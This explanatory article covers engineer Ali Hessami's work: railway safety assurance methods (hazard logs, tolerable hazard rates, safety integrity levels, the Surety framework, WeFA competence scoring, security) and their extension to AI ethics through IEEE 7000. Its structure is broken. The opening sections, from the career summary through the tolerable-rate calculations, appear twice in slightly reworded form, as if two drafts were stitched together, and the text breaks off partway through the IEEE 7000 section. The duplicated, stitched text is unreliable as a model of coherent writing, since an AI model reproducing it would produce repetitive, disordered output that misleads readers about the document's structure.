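# Ali Hessami on carrying safety assurance methods from safety-critical engineering to AI

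## Ali Hessami's career and the basic ideas of safety assurance

Ali Hessami is a systems engineer in London who has worked on the safety of industrial control systems and railways and, since 2017, on the ethics of artificial intelligence. He believes the methods used to establish confidence in the safety of trains can also establish confidence in the ethics and safety of AI systems. Engineers would look for ways a system could wrong people before it does, control those risks, and present the evidence for others to check.

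In *The case for ethics, it's the time now* (2019), Hessami includes ethical value among the qualities by which people judge a system, along with cost, reliability, safety and security. He complains that companies have mostly left questions of value to their marketing departments. He writes that digital technology brings "social hazards" and that concerns over safety, security and ethics need one integrated framework. He does not build that framework in the paper, so his claim depends on the older engineering methods and how well they carry over.

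### Career

Hessami's background is in designing advanced control systems for industry, according to *Ali Hessami*, a biography on IEEE.tv. The site is the video service of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes technical standards. In 1996, he and a team at Railtrack, the company that ran Britain's track and signalling after privatisation, designed a study of the safety risks of the whole national railway, as he recounts in *A Systems View of Railway Safety and Security* (2015). He is now director of research, development and innovation at Vega Systems, a London company, and represents the United Kingdom on safety committees of two standards bodies, the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). He also chairs the British subcommittee on machine learning,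 AI and cybersecurity standards for rail, according to *Ali G. Hessami*, a biography by the publisher IntechOpen.

Hessami moved into AI ethics through IEEE 7000, a standard that sets out a process for addressing ethical concerns during system design. IEEE approved the project in June 2016 and published the standard on 15 September 2021, according to IEEE (2021), which names Hessami as chair of the working group. Biographies differ slightly on his posts. According to IEEE.tv, he joined as technical editor in 2017 and later became chair, while CPDP's *Ali Hessami*, from a conference on privacy and data protection, can be read as giving him both posts until publication. The front matter of the standard, which was republished as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), shows that Hessami was chair and Annette Reilly was technical editor when the group finished its work.

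According to CPDP, in November 2018 Hessami also became vice chair and process architect of the IEEE programme now called CertifAIEd, which certifies the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems. He has since written a book, *Safer Agentic AI*, with Nell Watson.

IEEE requires anyone who lectures on its standards to present the views as personal, so the opinions in Hessami's talks and papers are Hessami's own. The text of IEEE 7000, by contrast, was written by a group of 43 people and went to a ballot.

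### How a railway argues that something is safe

European rail travel is very safe. For 2008–2010, the European Railway Agency put the death rate at 0.156 per billion kilometres for rail passengers, compared with 4.45 for people in cars and 0.101 for airline passengers. Hessami, who reproduces these figures, credits the steady improvement in transport largely to better regulation and to computing and communications technology. The figures therefore don't measure what assurance methods alone contributed.

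A railway cannot test new equipment by waiting to see whether it kills anyone, because a bad door design could run for years before its first death. In *Systems Assurance, Complexity and Emergence*, Hessami and Karcanias (2010) call letting accidents happen and then investigating them "tantamount to negligence". They object that the same accident can have many different causes, and that investigators, under legal pressure to find somebody responsible, may never get to the underlying ones. New technology, they add, also creates accidents that nobody has seen before.

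The people who build and run railway equipment have to argue in advance that it is acceptably safe. They list the ways it could hurt someone, estimate how often and how badly, decide what level of risk is acceptable, design controls to reach that level, and give the written argument to somebody with the power to refuse it. Hessami and Karcanias define most of the terms used in this work.

A **hazard** is an object, state or condition that could lead to an accident if nothing detects or contains it. This definition leaves "accident" unexplained, but the term is used for an event that causes loss, including harm to people, to a business or society, and to the natural habitat. For example, a passenger's coat caught in a closed train door is a hazard, which becomes an accident if the train pulls away and drags the passenger along the platform. Between the two there is time for a sensor, a guard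 or the driver to step in, which is why safety engineers put so much of their effort into hazards.

**Risk** is a forecast: the expected value of a future loss. In its simplest form the sum is

risk = f × p × L

where f is how often the hazard arises, p is the chance that it turns into an accident, and L is the loss when it does. A real model adds up many such terms, since one hazard can end in several ways. The sum also needs a common scale for different kinds of harm. British railways get one by counting an injury as a fraction of a death, a convention that somebody had to choose.

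Hessami treats safety as an **emergent property**, one that belongs to a whole system and to none of its parts alone. A train can be dangerous even if its door motor works perfectly, because whether a trapped coat causes an injury also depends on the sensor, how well the driver can see along the platform, and the rule for when a train may depart. He therefore counts people, processes and rules as parts of a railway, along with its automation and infrastructure.

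Hessami and Karcanias define **systems assurance** as ensuring and demonstrating that a system is likely to achieve its objectives without unacceptable loss. Ensuring and demonstrating are separate tasks, since a manufacturer could build a safe door but have no way to convince anyone that it is safe.

The **duty holder** is the organisation responsible for controlling a system's risks. Hessami and Karcanias use the term without defining it, but on a railway it is fairly clear who the duty holders are. According to Engineering X's *A systems approach to reducing train accident risk*, a case study of Britain's main lines, overall safety depends on the infrastructure manager, the train operators and the station operators. Each has to understand its risks in detail, put controls in place, check that they work and keep improving them.

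The 2010 paper also leaves **safety case** undefined. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) defines it as a structured argument, supported by a rigorous body of evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a given context. The case applies only to that context, so an argument that a door is safe on straight platforms with staff in attendance does not cover a curved platform without staff. Britain's railways adopted safety cases at privatisation, when industry experts brought over methods from the nuclear and oil industries.

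### A train door in twelve phases

All this work follows the life cycle, the sequence of phases a system goes through from first concept to scrapping. Hessami divides it into twelve phases, each with its own safety tasks. Suppose a manufacturer is developing a new powered door for passenger trains.

In phase 1, concept definition, the team has little more than a sketch of the door, the train and the people around them. It asks what could go wrong and compares its answers with the hazards the industry already knows. Railtrack's catalogue includes "Passengers in Path of Closing Train Doors", which covers people struck by a door, people caught in one as the train moves off, and people whose clothing catches as they try to board a moving train. The team also opens a hazard log, a record of every hazard and what the team has done about it, and adds to it in each phase until the door goes out of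 service.

In phase 2 the team defines the door and its operating context in detail. It writes a safety plan, reviews past experience, and works through operating scenarios step by step to see how each might depart from normal. It also identifies the functions that safety depends on, such as sensing an obstruction or stopping the train from moving off with a door open. In phase 3, risk analysis and evaluation, the team sets a maximum tolerable frequency for each hazard. In phase 4 it turns the results into requirements and grades each safety function by how dependable it has to be. In phase 5, architecture and apportionment, it divides those requirements among the parts, such as the sensor and the controller.

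In phase 6 the team designs the door, justifies the design decisions that affect safety, and prepares the first safety case. This generic product safety case covers the door as a product, regardless of which train it is fitted to. Phase 7 is manufacture, which has its own safety controls.

In phase 8, system integration, the team integrates the door with the train. They check the interfaces and work out the application conditions, which are the things a user must do for the safety argument to hold, such as having maintenance staff clean the sensor every month. In phase 9, validation, the team tests the door in its real setting and produces a second document, the specific application safety case, for this door on this train in this service. The team then seeks approval. In phase 10, acceptance, assessors examine that case, the application conditions go into the operating and maintenance manuals,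 and the team closes the outstanding actions and hands over the hazard log.

Phase 11 covers operation, maintenance and monitoring, and lasts longer than all the other phases together. Staff collect safety statistics and enter new hazards in the log. If the manufacturer wants to change the door's software, somebody has to analyse the risk of the change before it is installed. Phase 12, decommissioning, also has its own safety plan and hazard analysis.

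Hessami calls the idea that safety requirements begin in phase 4 "unreal and untrue", because regulations, contracts and experience with similar systems supply many of them on the first day of a project. The team discovers others only at integration, when the parts first work together, and must then go back and revise the requirements.

### Who decides what is tolerable

The rest depends on two numbers from the steps above. Phase 3 produces the tolerable hazard rate (THR), the highest frequency at which a hazard may occur while its risk stays tolerable. Phase 4 produces the safety integrity level (SIL), a grade for how dependable a safety function must be.

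An example with invented figures shows how the one leads to the other. A railway tolerates one death in a hundred years from passengers caught in doors, and one such incident in a thousand is fatal. The THR is then ten incidents a year across the network. Faults in the door controller are allowed to cause a tenth of these, or one a year. If a thousand trains each run for 5,000 hours a year, the controller is allowed to fail dangerously at most once in five million hours.

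The supplier now looks up the grade. IEC 61508, the international standard from which the railway standards are derived, defines four grades, SIL 1 to SIL 4. For a function in continuous use, SIL 1 allows one dangerous failure in 100,000 to one million hours. Each further level is ten times as strict, so SIL 4 allows one in 100 million to one billion hours. A rate of one dangerous failure in five million hours falls under SIL 2.

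Nobody can run a controller for long enough to confirm the highest safety integrity levels (SILs) by testing. Software mistakes also differ from worn parts, which fail at random, because the same mistake is in every copy and causes a failure when particular conditions trigger it. Engineers call such faults systematic. For these faults, a SIL in practice specifies the methods a supplier must use, and higher levels require stricter design and checking.

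Hessami and Karcanias think the SIL is closer to a measure of reliability than of safety, since it grades the frequency of failures "without much regard to the consequences". They also object that failures are classed as dangerous although nobody has defined a unit for danger. They prefer the THR because it takes in who is exposed and how much risk is tolerable, but they also criticise it for relying on a system's past record. That record mostly reflects random failures, while modern software-heavy systems suffer mainly from systematic ones. I think the objection to the SIL is fair, but the calculation above suggests that it applies mostly to a SIL that a supplier picks alone, because one derived from a THR already takes the consequences into account.

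## Ali Hessami's career and the basic ideas of safety assurance

Ali Hessami is a systems engineer in London who has worked on the safety of industrial control systems and railways and, since 2017, on the ethics of artificial intelligence. He believes the methods railways use to build confidence in the safety of their trains can also be used to build confidence in the ethics and safety of AI systems. Engineers would identify how a system could wrong people before it does so, control those risks, and present the evidence for others to check.

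In his own paper, *The case for ethics, it's the time now* (2019), Hessami counts ethical value among the qualities by which people judge a system, along with cost, reliability, safety and security. He complains that companies have mostly left questions of value to their marketing departments. He writes that digital technology brings "social hazards" and that concerns over safety, security and ethics need one integrated framework. He calls for this framework but does not build it, so his argument depends on the older engineering methods and how well they carry over.

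### Career

Hessami has a background in designing advanced control systems for industry, according to *Ali Hessami*, a biography on IEEE.tv, the video site of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes technical standards. In 1996, he and a team at Railtrack, the company that ran Britain's track and signalling after privatisation, designed a study of the safety risks of the whole national railway, as he recounts in *A Systems View of Railway Safety and Security* (2015). He is now director of research, development and innovation at Vega Systems, a London company. He also represents the United Kingdom on safety committees of two standards bodies, the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). He still works on railways, and chairs the British subcommittee on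 machine learning, AI and cybersecurity standards for rail, according to *Ali G. Hessami*, a biography by the publisher IntechOpen.

He moved into AI ethics through IEEE 7000, a standard that sets out a process for addressing ethical concerns during system design. IEEE (2021) lists Hessami as chair of the working group and dates the project's approval to June 2016 and the standard's publication to 15 September 2021. Biographies differ slightly on his posts: IEEE.tv has him as technical editor from 2017 and chair later, while CPDP's *Ali Hessami*, from a conference on privacy and data protection, seems to give him both posts until publication. The front matter of the standard, which ISO and IEC adopted as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), lists Hessami as chair and Annette Reilly as technical editor when the group finished its work.

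According to CPDP, Hessami also became vice chair and process architect in November 2018 of IEEE's programme for certifying the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems, now called CertifAIEd. He has since written a book, *Safer Agentic AI*, with Nell Watson.

IEEE requires anyone who lectures on its standards to present their views as personal, so Hessami's talks express his own opinions rather than IEEE's. But a group of 43 people wrote the text of IEEE 7000, which also went to a ballot.

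### How a railway argues that something is safe

European rail travel is very safe. The European Railway Agency put the death rate for 2008–2010 at 0.156 per billion passenger kilometres for rail, compared with 4.45 for people in cars and 0.101 for airline passengers. Hessami reproduces these figures and credits the steady improvement in transport largely to better regulation and to computing and communications technology, so the figures don't measure what assurance methods contributed by themselves.

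A railway cannot test new equipment by waiting to see whether it kills anyone, because a bad door design could run for years before its first death. Hessami and Karcanias (2010), in *Systems Assurance, Complexity and Emergence*, call letting accidents happen and then investigating them "tantamount to negligence". They raise further objections to learning from accidents. The same accident can have many different causes, and investigators, under legal pressure to find somebody responsible, may never reach the underlying ones. New technology also causes accidents that nobody has seen before.

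So the people who build and run railway equipment have to argue in advance that it is safe enough. They list the ways it could hurt someone, estimate how often and how badly, decide what level of risk is acceptable, design controls to reach that level, and give the written argument to someone with the power to reject it. Hessami and Karcanias define most of the terms used in this work.

A *hazard* is an object, state or condition that could lead to an accident if nothing detects or contains it. They do not define *accident*, but use it for an event that causes loss, which covers harm to people, to a business or society, and to the natural habitat. For example, a passenger's coat caught in a closed train door is a hazard, and it leads to an accident if the train pulls away and drags the passenger along the platform. Before that happens, there is time for a sensor to detect the hazard or for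 a guard or the driver to intervene, which is why safety engineers put so much of their effort into hazards.

*Risk* is a forecast: the expected value of a future loss. In its simplest form the sum is

risk = f × p × L

where f is how often the hazard arises, p is the chance that it turns into an accident, and L is the loss when it does. A real model adds up many such terms, since one hazard can end in several ways. The sum also needs a common scale for different kinds of harm. British railways get one by counting an injury as a fraction of a death, a convention that somebody had to choose.

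Hessami treats safety as an *emergent property*, which belongs to a whole system and to none of its parts alone. A train can be dangerous even if its door motor works perfectly, because whether a trapped coat leads to an injury also depends on the sensor, how well the driver can see along the platform, and the rule for when a train may depart. He therefore includes people, processes and rules in his picture of a railway, along with automation and infrastructure.

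Hessami and Karcanias define *systems assurance* as ensuring and demonstrating that a system is likely to achieve its objectives without unacceptable loss. Ensuring and demonstrating are separate tasks, since a manufacturer could build a safe door but have no way to convince anyone that it was safe.

The *duty holder* is the organisation responsible for controlling a system's risks. Hessami and Karcanias use the term without defining it, but on a railway it is fairly clear who the duty holders are. According to Engineering X's *A systems approach to reducing train accident risk*, a case study of Britain's main lines, overall safety depends on the infrastructure manager, the train operators and the station operators. They have to understand the risks in detail, put controls in place, check that these work and keep improving them.

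The 2010 paper also leaves *safety case* undefined. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) defines it as a structured argument, supported by a rigorous body of evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a given context. Because the argument applies only to that context, an argument that a door is safe at straight, staffed platforms does not cover a curved, unstaffed one. Safety cases came to prominence on Britain's railways at privatisation, when industry experts brought over methods from the nuclear and oil industries.

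### A train door in twelve phases

All this work follows the life cycle, the sequence of phases from a system's first concept to its scrapping. Hessami divides it into twelve phases, each with its own safety tasks. Suppose a manufacturer is developing a new powered door for passenger trains.

In phase 1, concept definition, the team has little more than a sketch of the door, the train and the people around them. It asks what could go wrong and compares its answers with the hazards the industry already knows. One entry in Railtrack's catalogue, "Passengers in Path of Closing Train Doors", covers people struck by a door, people caught in one as the train moves off, and people whose clothing catches as they try to board a moving train. The team also opens the hazard log in this phase. This running record of every hazard and what the team has done about it stays open until the door goes out of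 service.

In phase 2 the team defines the door and its operating context in detail. It writes a safety plan, reviews past experience, and works through operating scenarios step by step to see how each might depart from normal. It also identifies the functions that safety depends on, such as sensing an obstruction or stopping the train from moving off with a door open. Phase 3 is risk analysis and evaluation, which ends with a maximum tolerable frequency for each hazard. In phase 4 the team turns the results into requirements and grades each safety function by how dependable it has to be. In phase 5, architecture and apportionment, it divides those requirements among the parts, such as the sensor and the controller.

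In phase 6 the team designs the door, justifies the design decisions that affect safety, and prepares the first safety case. This generic product safety case covers the door regardless of which train it is fitted to. Manufacture follows in phase 7.

In phase 8, system integration, the team fits the door to the train, checks the interfaces and works out the application conditions, which are the things a user must do for the safety argument to hold. One such condition might be that maintenance staff clean the sensor every month. In phase 9, validation, the team tests the door in its real setting and prepares a second document, the specific application safety case, for this door on this train in this service. It then seeks approval. In phase 10, acceptance, assessors examine that case, the application conditions go into the operating and maintenance manuals, and the team closes the outstanding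 actions and hands over the hazard log.

Phase 11 covers operation, maintenance and monitoring. Staff collect safety statistics and enter new hazards in the log. If the manufacturer wants to change the door's software, somebody has to analyse the risk before the change is made. Phase 12, decommissioning, also has a safety plan and hazard analysis.

Hessami calls the idea that safety requirements begin in phase 4 "unreal and untrue", because regulations, contracts and experience with similar systems supply many of them at the start of a project. Others become clear only at integration, when the parts first work together, and the team then has to revise what it had written.

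### Who decides what is tolerable

The rest depends on numbers from two of the steps above. Phase 3 produces the tolerable hazard rate (THR), the highest frequency at which a hazard may occur while its risk stays tolerable. Phase 4 produces the safety integrity level (SIL), a grade for how dependable a safety function must be.

An example with invented figures shows how a tolerable level of risk leads to a limit on equipment failures. A railway tolerates one death every hundred years from passengers being caught in doors, and one in a thousand such incidents is fatal. The tolerable hazard rate (THR) is then ten incidents a year across the network. Faults in the door controllers are allowed to cause a tenth of these, or one a year. If a thousand trains each run for 5,000 hours a year, the limit is one dangerous controller failure per five million train hours.

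The supplier now looks up the grade. IEC 61508, the international standard on which the railway standards are based, defines four. For a function in continuous use, SIL 1 allows one dangerous failure per 100,000 to one million hours. Each further level is ten times as strict, so SIL 4 allows one per 100 million to one billion hours. One failure in five million hours falls under SIL 2.

Nobody can run a controller for long enough to confirm the highest safety integrity levels (SILs) by testing. A software mistake is also present in every copy and causes a failure when the right conditions trigger it, whereas a worn part fails at random. Engineers call faults like the software mistake systematic. For these faults, a SIL is in practice a rule about method, and a higher level requires the supplier to design and check more strictly.

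A CENELEC report, TR 50451, sets out who is responsible for the THRs and SILs. Hessami says the Railtrack study influenced it. The infrastructure manager and the train operators know the working railway, so they, rather than the suppliers, identify the main hazards, analyse the risks and set the THRs. Suppliers use the published THRs to work out which hazards their product affects and what share of each they are responsible for, and then derive the SIL. A safety regulator, often a government appointee, oversees both groups.

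Hessami and Karcanias consider the SIL closer to a measure of reliability than of safety, since it grades the frequency of failures "without much regard to the consequences". This objection is strongest when a supplier picks a SIL without a THR, because a SIL worked out from a THR, as in the calculation above, already accounts for the consequences. They also object that failures are classed as dangerous although nobody has declared a unit for danger. They prefer the THR but criticise it too, for relying on a system's past record. That record mostly reflects random failures, while modern systems full of software suffer mainly from systematic ones.

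Somebody also has to work out the THRs, which is difficult in practice. Hessami warns that one country could be misled by borrowing another's safety requirements, because national culture shapes the hazards. In 2015 he knew of only one study that had covered a whole railway, the one at Railtrack. Without such a study, suppliers have to piece their requirements together from standards, regulations, older products and the customer's requests, an approach Hessami calls "the next best alternative".

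## How Hessami's assurance framework works and what it did on the railways

Hessami builds his framework around hazards rather than accidents. An engineer who starts from a hazard can trace all its possible causes and consequences and look for points at which to stop it, whereas an investigator who starts from an accident follows one chain of events back from one loss. Hessami and Karcanias add that waiting for accidents is getting more expensive because of greater public awareness and more regulation and litigation.

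They also call it a fallacy to forecast a system's safety from the record of similar systems, on the assumption that the future will be like the past. According to *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), a growing number of losses involve interactions among components that all work as designed. Failure records for each component would not reveal these.

Hessami and Karcanias write that standards adopted hazard rates and SILs because designers found it hard to connect a fault in their product with deaths and injuries among its users. Designers can work to a SIL without making that connection, because it leaves the consequences out. Hessami and Karcanias would prefer a set of lead indicators, which give warning before an accident, and lag indicators, which count the harm afterwards. For a door, the number of faulty sensors that maintenance staff find each month could be a lead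 indicator, and the number of injured passengers a lag indicator.

### Seven stages of risk assessment

In their Surety framework, Hessami and Karcanias combine risk assessment (working out what could go wrong and what to do about it) with risk management (keeping the risks under control afterwards). They consider both almost universal, and leave building the system itself to specialists in each field. For the assessment process, they cite Railtrack's safety manual, known as the Yellow Book.

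The assessment has seven stages: hazard identification, causal analysis, consequence analysis, loss analysis, options analysis, impact analysis and demonstration of compliance. An example with invented figures shows how they fit together. A small railway is worried about its train doors. In hazard identification, the team records one hazard, a door that opens while the train is moving.

In causal analysis the team asks how this could happen, perhaps through a worn lock, a software fault or a passenger pulling the emergency handle, and adds up the frequencies. The total comes to 0.1 times a year, or once every ten years. Consequence analysis follows the hazard forward. Usually nobody is leaning on the door, or the driver stops in time, but 1 occurrence in 20 causes an accident. Loss analysis then estimates the harm, and finds that each accident costs 0.5 lives on average. The risk is

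0.1 × 1/20 × 0.5 = 0.0025 deaths a year

The railway has decided that it can tolerate 0.001. To find the THR, the team keeps the last two figures and works out what the first would have to be:

0.001 ÷ (1/20 × 0.5) = 0.04 times a year

A door may therefore open in motion once every 25 years, and at present it happens once every ten.

In options analysis the team looks for ways to close the gap. It could fit better locks, or keep the old ones and add a device that brakes the train as soon as a door opens. If the device reduced the share of openings that cause an accident from 1 in 20 to 1 in 50, the risk would fall to 0.001, and the THR would rise to 0.1 a year. The THR therefore depends on the rest of the train as well as the door, so somebody has to recalculate it when another part of the train changes.

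Impact analysis assesses what each option would achieve, what it would cost and what new risks it would create. For example, sudden braking can knock over standing passengers, and Railtrack's catalogue lists "abnormal deceleration" as a separate hazard. In the last stage, the railway demonstrates to the regulator that the remaining risk is within the limit.

International risk standards treat choosing remedies as a separate step after assessment. Hessami (2019), in *Perspectives on Risk, Assessment and Management Paradigms*, argues that it should be part of the assessment, because a team has to compare its options before it can show that it has reduced the risk enough. He also complains that the standards outline the process without providing methods, so many assessors follow whatever their software tool requires.

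In his view, a risk figure is clear only if it comes with the kind of consequence, who or what is exposed, the hazard that starts it, the likelihood, and the extent of the loss. In the door example, a risk of 0.0025 deaths a year could mean one accident every 200 years with an average of 0.5 deaths, or one every 40,000 years that kills a hundred people. Many passengers and regulators would not treat those as equal.

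The same chapter pairs hazards with opportunities and risks with rewards. A railway that wanted faster doors would weigh the estimated injuries against the estimated time saved.

### Seven principles of risk management

The management side of the framework has seven principles, which Hessami and Karcanias take from Hessami's *A systems framework for safety and security* (2004). The examples below are invented.

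| Principle | What it could mean for the doors |
|---|---|
| Proactivity | Managers set a policy and a budget for door safety before anything has gone wrong |
| Prevention | Engineers fit better locks |
| Protection and containment | The train brakes automatically if a door opens |
| Preparedness and response | Crews practise stopping other trains and reaching a person on the track |
| Recovery and restoration | The railway cares for the injured, inspects its other trains and restores the service |
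| Organisation and learning | Staff report near misses, and a named manager acts on the reports |
| Continual enhancement | The railway tightens its limits as locks improve |

Prevention, protection, response and recovery cover an accident in order, from before it starts until after it is over. Hessami and Karcanias hold that a duty holder must satisfy all seven principles before anyone can have enough confidence in the system, so a railway with excellent locks but no plan for a person on the track would fall short. The scheme still includes learning from accidents, but the railway no longer relies on it alone.

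Failures in the organisational principles can be as serious as failures in locks and brakes. A hazard log is of little use if staff don't report the hazards they see. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* describes the Texas City refinery, where several assessments of the company's culture agreed that managers had discouraged staff from reporting safety problems upward.

In *Complexity, Emergence and the Challenges of Assurance* (2011), Hessami and Karcanias suggest applying the principles at every scale from a whole industry to a single mission. Their example is cosmetics containing nanoparticles, which can pass through the skin into the blood with effects that nobody then understood. They call frameworks like theirs "the most potent weapon" against such uncertainty. But they do not assess the cosmetics, and it is hard to see how they could have completed the consequence and loss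 stages without research into those effects. Applying the framework would at least have made it obvious that this research was missing.

### The Railtrack study

Hessami had used much of the assessment process on a far larger problem before he published the Surety framework. That study, which he and his team began at Railtrack in 1996, covered the risks to passengers, workers, and the railway's neighbours, meaning people who live near the line or use level crossings. Hessami writes that it took three years, although he dates its report to 1997.

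The team held workshops with people from many parts of the industry. It showed them drawings and photographs of "A Day in the Life of a Railway Passenger", in which someone enters a station, uses the facilities, goes to the platform, boards a train, travels, gets off and leaves. At each scene, the participants asked how events could depart from normal and endanger the passenger, allowing for differences in age and luggage. They identified 101 hazards to passengers. Similar workshops produced lists of 119 hazards to workers, whose day included driving and maintaining trains, and 64 to neighbours. The participants rechecked the list of passenger hazards after the workshops, and independent safety consultancies verified the hazards against other sources.

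Many of these 284 hazards had similar causes, so the team grouped them into "core hazards". Hessami lists 20 for passengers, 17 for workers and 10 for neighbours. "Loss of balance", for example, combines passengers' falls on level ground, on stairs and escalators, inside trains, and while getting on or off.

The team had to use judgement in deciding what counted as a hazard. Counting every time someone lifted luggage would have produced a meaninglessly high number, so the team counted only errors in handling a heavy load. It decided that a door failing to open was not a hazard in itself. But passengers need doors to escape a fire, so the team treated working doors as one of the barriers that stop a fire from becoming a disaster.

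The team built causal, consequence and loss models for the core hazards, which correspond to the second, third and fourth stages of the Surety assessment. One of these hazards is an out-of-control train approaching the buffers at the end of the track. The team took the frequencies of the causes from a national safety database and reports by the Health and Safety Executive, a government safety body. It relied on expert judgement for the consequences, and separated collisions at speeds the buffers could absorb from faster ones. It ignored two systems that brake a train automatically, because few trains had them at the time.

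Hessami's study therefore depended on the kind of historical data that he and Karcanias later warned against. The workshops partly made up for this, because participants could think of hazards that had not yet caused an accident, but they could not reliably estimate how often those hazards would occur. The buffer model would also have needed revision as soon as automatic braking became common.

The team produced three published hazard logs and what Hessami calls the first integrated risk model of a total railway system. Railtrack could use the model to estimate how a new technology or a change in operations would affect safety across the network. The model also produced THRs for suppliers to use, covering all the published groups of hazards, although Hessami does not print the values. The designers of the European Train Control System later adopted the idea of core hazards.

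Hessami is describing his own work, and he does not compare accidents before and after the study. His account is good evidence that a team can apply the method to an entire national railway, but it does not show how many accidents the study prevented.

### Measuring competence with WeFA

Hessami thinks the human side of railway safety has improved more slowly than the equipment. He blames the assumption that any qualified person who follows a set procedure will produce good work. He believes the 2011 European standard for safety-critical railway software was potentially the first to set formal competence requirements, for ten roles such as designer, tester and validator. He welcomes the standard but calls it "just a start".

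His own approach uses Weighted Factors Analysis (WeFA), a method of breaking a goal into factors that help it, called drivers, and factors that hinder it, called inhibitors. Each factor carries a weight for how strongly it affects the goal. When the goal is competence in a job, Hessami's model has six drivers:

- knowledge and understanding of the field
- skill and relevant experience
- psychological and physical factors and behaviour, including motivation
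- efficiency and avoiding waste
- quality, excellence and consistency
- adaptability, innovation and creativity

The three inhibitors are a lack of relevant new learning, a lack of relevant practice, and recurrent errors and violations.

These nine factors are the same for every job. For each role, a panel of experts breaks them into more specific factors until each can be measured. For a door software tester, the panel might divide experience into the number of controllers tested and the variety of trains they were for, with a long gap since the last project as an inhibitor. The panel also sets the weights, and each factor needs a scale of measurement. Hessami and Karcanias refer to *Formalization of Weighted Factors Analysis*, a 2002 paper by Hunter and Hessami, for the arithmetic that turns this structure into a score.

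After a review, staff can use the finished model to assess themselves. It distinguishes up to five levels, from apprentice to leader, and helps identify the training a person needs. Hessami wants employers to use it to develop staff, not as a weapon against them.

Some of the factors appear to overlap. A tester who has been away from the work for years could lose marks under both experience and lack of practice, unless the panel allowed for this when it chose the weights. Hessami also reports no test of whether people with high scores make fewer mistakes, which an employer would want to know before relying on the model for safety-critical work.

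### A single number for resilience

Hessami and Karcanias want to use the same kind of structure to score an entire system. For each of the seven management principles, experts would identify the factors that influence it, arrange them in a hierarchy and calculate an index. They would then combine the seven indices into one figure, the System Integrity and Resilience Index (SIRI), and compare it with a desirable or tolerable level. Neither the 2010 nor the 2011 paper includes a rule for combining the indices or a SIRI for a real system.

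Hessami recommends numbers as a way to escape the subjectivity he sees in much safety and security management. But he also says that the expert weights in the competence model make it fit the values, preferences and perhaps the culture of the workplace. Weights that express a group's values are not objective in the ordinary sense. *Multi-Criteria Decision Making in Chemical and Process Engineering* (2024), a review of methods for choosing between options, uses the label "subjective weighting methods" for techniques that calculate weights from decision-makers' comparisons between criteria, even when the calculation is exact.

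The choice of weights can decide the result. Suppose that two railways receive marks out of ten for prevention and for recovery. The first gets 9 and 5, the second 6 and 8. If a panel takes a plain weighted average and gives prevention 70% of the weight, the first railway wins by 7.8 to 6.6. If it gives prevention 30%, the second wins by 7.4 to 6.2. The panels could agree on every fact about the two railways and still rank them differently. (The marks are invented, and Hessami might combine them in another way.)

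An index could still be useful. It would make experts state their priorities and apply them consistently to every system, and outsiders could try other weights to see whether the ranking changes. Hessami and Karcanias would also keep the separate index for each principle, so a regulator could spot a railway with a poor recovery plan even if its total was good. However, they criticise the SIL for calling failures dangerous without a unit of danger, and SIRI has no unit either. Over enough years, people can compare a forecast of deaths with the actual number, but there is no obvious count to compare with a resilience score.

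### From safety to security

The Railtrack study left out security threats. According to Hessami, the industry was then mainly concerned with safety and saw no immediate danger of attack. The team did include some deliberate acts, such as vandalism, trespass and throwing objects at trains, but did not examine the railway's vulnerabilities as a system. Terrorists later attacked railways in Europe and Asia, and Hessami concluded that railways needed to assure security alongside safety.

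He had already made the theoretical case in 2004, when he described security as analogous to safety, with the main difference that somebody intends the harm. Hessami and Karcanias define a threat as a person or system that means to cause harm, and a vulnerability as a flaw that makes the harm possible. In their analogy, vulnerabilities take the place of hazards. The team identifies them, studies their causes and how an attack could escalate, estimates the risk, and plans how to remove the flaw or contain the damage.

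They usually prefer to start from vulnerabilities because a duty holder can inspect its own system, while nobody can foresee every attacker. For very large or open systems, they accept that people often have to concentrate on the threats. They note that the five-colour scale of terrorist threat then used in the United States graded only the threat, whereas a risk also includes the potential loss. They consider the SIL better suited to measuring vulnerability than safety, since vulnerability is built into a system.

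The calculation is harder to transfer than the list of steps. A door lock wears out at much the same rate whatever the railway does elsewhere, but a saboteur who finds the lock too strong can try the signalling instead, and can wait for the day when an attack would do most damage. The frequency of attacks and the size of the loss depend partly on the defences, so a THR based on past attacks could mislead. Hessami makes the same objection to forecasting from past performance, and it applies more strongly to attackers than to software.

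Hessami proposes to handle safety and security together, with a shared log of threats and vulnerabilities, a "surety case" that covers both, and one management system. He expects this to save time and money. Johnson and Kelly (2019), at the University of York, are more doubtful about unified methods. Safety and security teams use different processes, language and philosophies, and Johnson and Kelly argue that many joint methods look unified only because they disregard some of these difficulties. No such method had been widely adopted when they wrote. They instead propose a framework built on a core set of assurance principles. Hessami's method was also short of data, since he wrote in 2015 that railways still needed a catalogue of security threats and vulnerabilities to match the one Railtrack had made for safety.

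## How the methods were adapted to AI ethics and AI agents

After extending his railway methods from safety to security, Hessami applied them to values such as fairness, privacy and dignity in AI, mainly through two IEEE projects. Developers follow the IEEE 7000 standard while designing a system, and assessors use the CertifAIEd programme to judge a particular product. He still presents the two together, for instance in *Recent Advances in the Assessment and Certification of AI Ethics*, a talk IEEE publicised in 2026.

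### IEEE 7000, from context to Case for Ethics

*A Unifying Standard for Ethical Excellence in AI Systems* (Amavasai and Hessami, 2025) describes IEEE 7000, a process for finding and reducing ethical risks. In an invented example, a train operator wants software that decides passengers' compensation claims for delays.

The team starts with the context and the concept of operations, a description of how the system will work and how people will interact with it. It identifies the main stakeholders, the end users, and the culture and society around them. For the claims software, the stakeholders and users would include passengers, the staff who now read the claims, and people who write English badly.

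Next the team asks the stakeholder groups which values matter to them and what worries them, much as Railtrack asked people in its workshops to walk through a passenger's day. Under the standard, the team draws on three ethical theories, which Hessami (2024) sums up in *Ethical Assurance of Technology through Standardisation & Certification*. In utilitarianism, the best choice is the one that brings the greatest happiness to the greatest number. In duty ethics, people should act as if they were making a law for everyone. Virtue ethics is concerned with how a system affects people's character. Applying different theories can raise different concerns. A utilitarian might welcome software that pays most passengers faster, while a duty ethicist might object that it rejects others without giving a reason.

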